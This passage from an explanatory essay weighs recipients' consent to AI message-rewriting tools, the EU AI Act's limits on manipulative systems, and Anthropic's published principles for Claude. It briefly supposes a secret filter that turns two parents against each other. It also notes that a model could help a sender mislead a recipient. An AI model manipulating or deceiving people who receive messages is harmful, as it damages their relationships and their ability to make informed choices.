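| Revertible | Can she turn it off and permanently erase the data? | Can he withdraw his agreement and get his messages erased? |
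| Specific | Can she choose whom she uses it with and what it does? | Can he accept help with grammar but object to invented feelings? |
| Unburdensome | Can she find and manage the settings easily? | Can he object without installing the app or starting a fight? |

No product described here would do well in the last column. But recipients shouldn't get a veto over everything. Nobody needs a partner's permission to ask a friend whether a text sounds rude, and a wife who writes in her second language shouldn't have to ask her husband before fixing her verbs. A controlling husband might use that veto to cut her off from help. Mia's father also has no right to see the furious draft her mother decided not to send.

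The case for asking the recipient's consent gets stronger as the tool does more. The sender doesn't need consent for spelling help. She seems to need it to upload years of his private messages, because they contain his words and perhaps his secrets. She also seems to need it to let software send him replies she hasn't read, since he reasonably believes he is talking to her. A suggested rewrite that she has checked falls somewhere in between, and her main obligation then is to be accurate about what she feels and intends. Whether she should also mention the AI is a separate dilemma, because she can lose his goodwill by being honest about it.

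Couples can settle much of this in advance, at a calm moment. Separated parents who communicate only through lawyers and an app probably can't, so for them the provider's rules matter more.

### Law and developers' rules

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban would rarely apply to an ordinary rewriting tool, because it covers only systems that appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

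In principle, the ban could protect recipients, because the harm can fall on someone other than the person whose decision the system distorts. It might cover a secret filter that turned two parents against each other, but almost certainly not a polite suggestion that the sender can read and ignore. A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, which don't include anger at an ex.

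The Act's transparency rules mostly leave private messages alone:

- Providers must make sure people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system. Mia's father is arguably interacting with her mother when she sends him a rewritten text. It's less clear what he is doing if her software answers him by itself.
- Providers must also mark AI-generated text in a form that machines can detect. This doesn't apply to tools that assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. A company that says its rewrites never change the meaning is therefore also making a case for its own exemption.
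- People and organisations that use AI must disclose AI-generated text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest, which an apology to a sister is not. In any case, the Act's duties for those who use AI systems don't cover personal, non-professional use.

These transparency duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving existing systems longer to add the marks. The timing matters little to Mia's father, because the rules don't require her mother to tell him about the AI.

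Developers' own rules go further in protecting users. Anthropic publishes a constitution describing how it wants Claude to behave. Anthropic says that under this constitution good guidance should be honest and preserve the user's autonomy, and that it has begun to monitor how well Claude follows these principles. It also says Claude shouldn't give overconfident verdicts after hearing only one side. A model that followed this advice would be less likely to tell the woman with the cancelled dates that her boyfriend doesn't care about her.

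These principles concern what Claude tells the person asking for a message and leave open what it owes the recipient. When Mia's father asks for a text that sounds grateful, a model can be honest with him, respect his choice, and still help him mislead Mia's mother about Christmas Eve.
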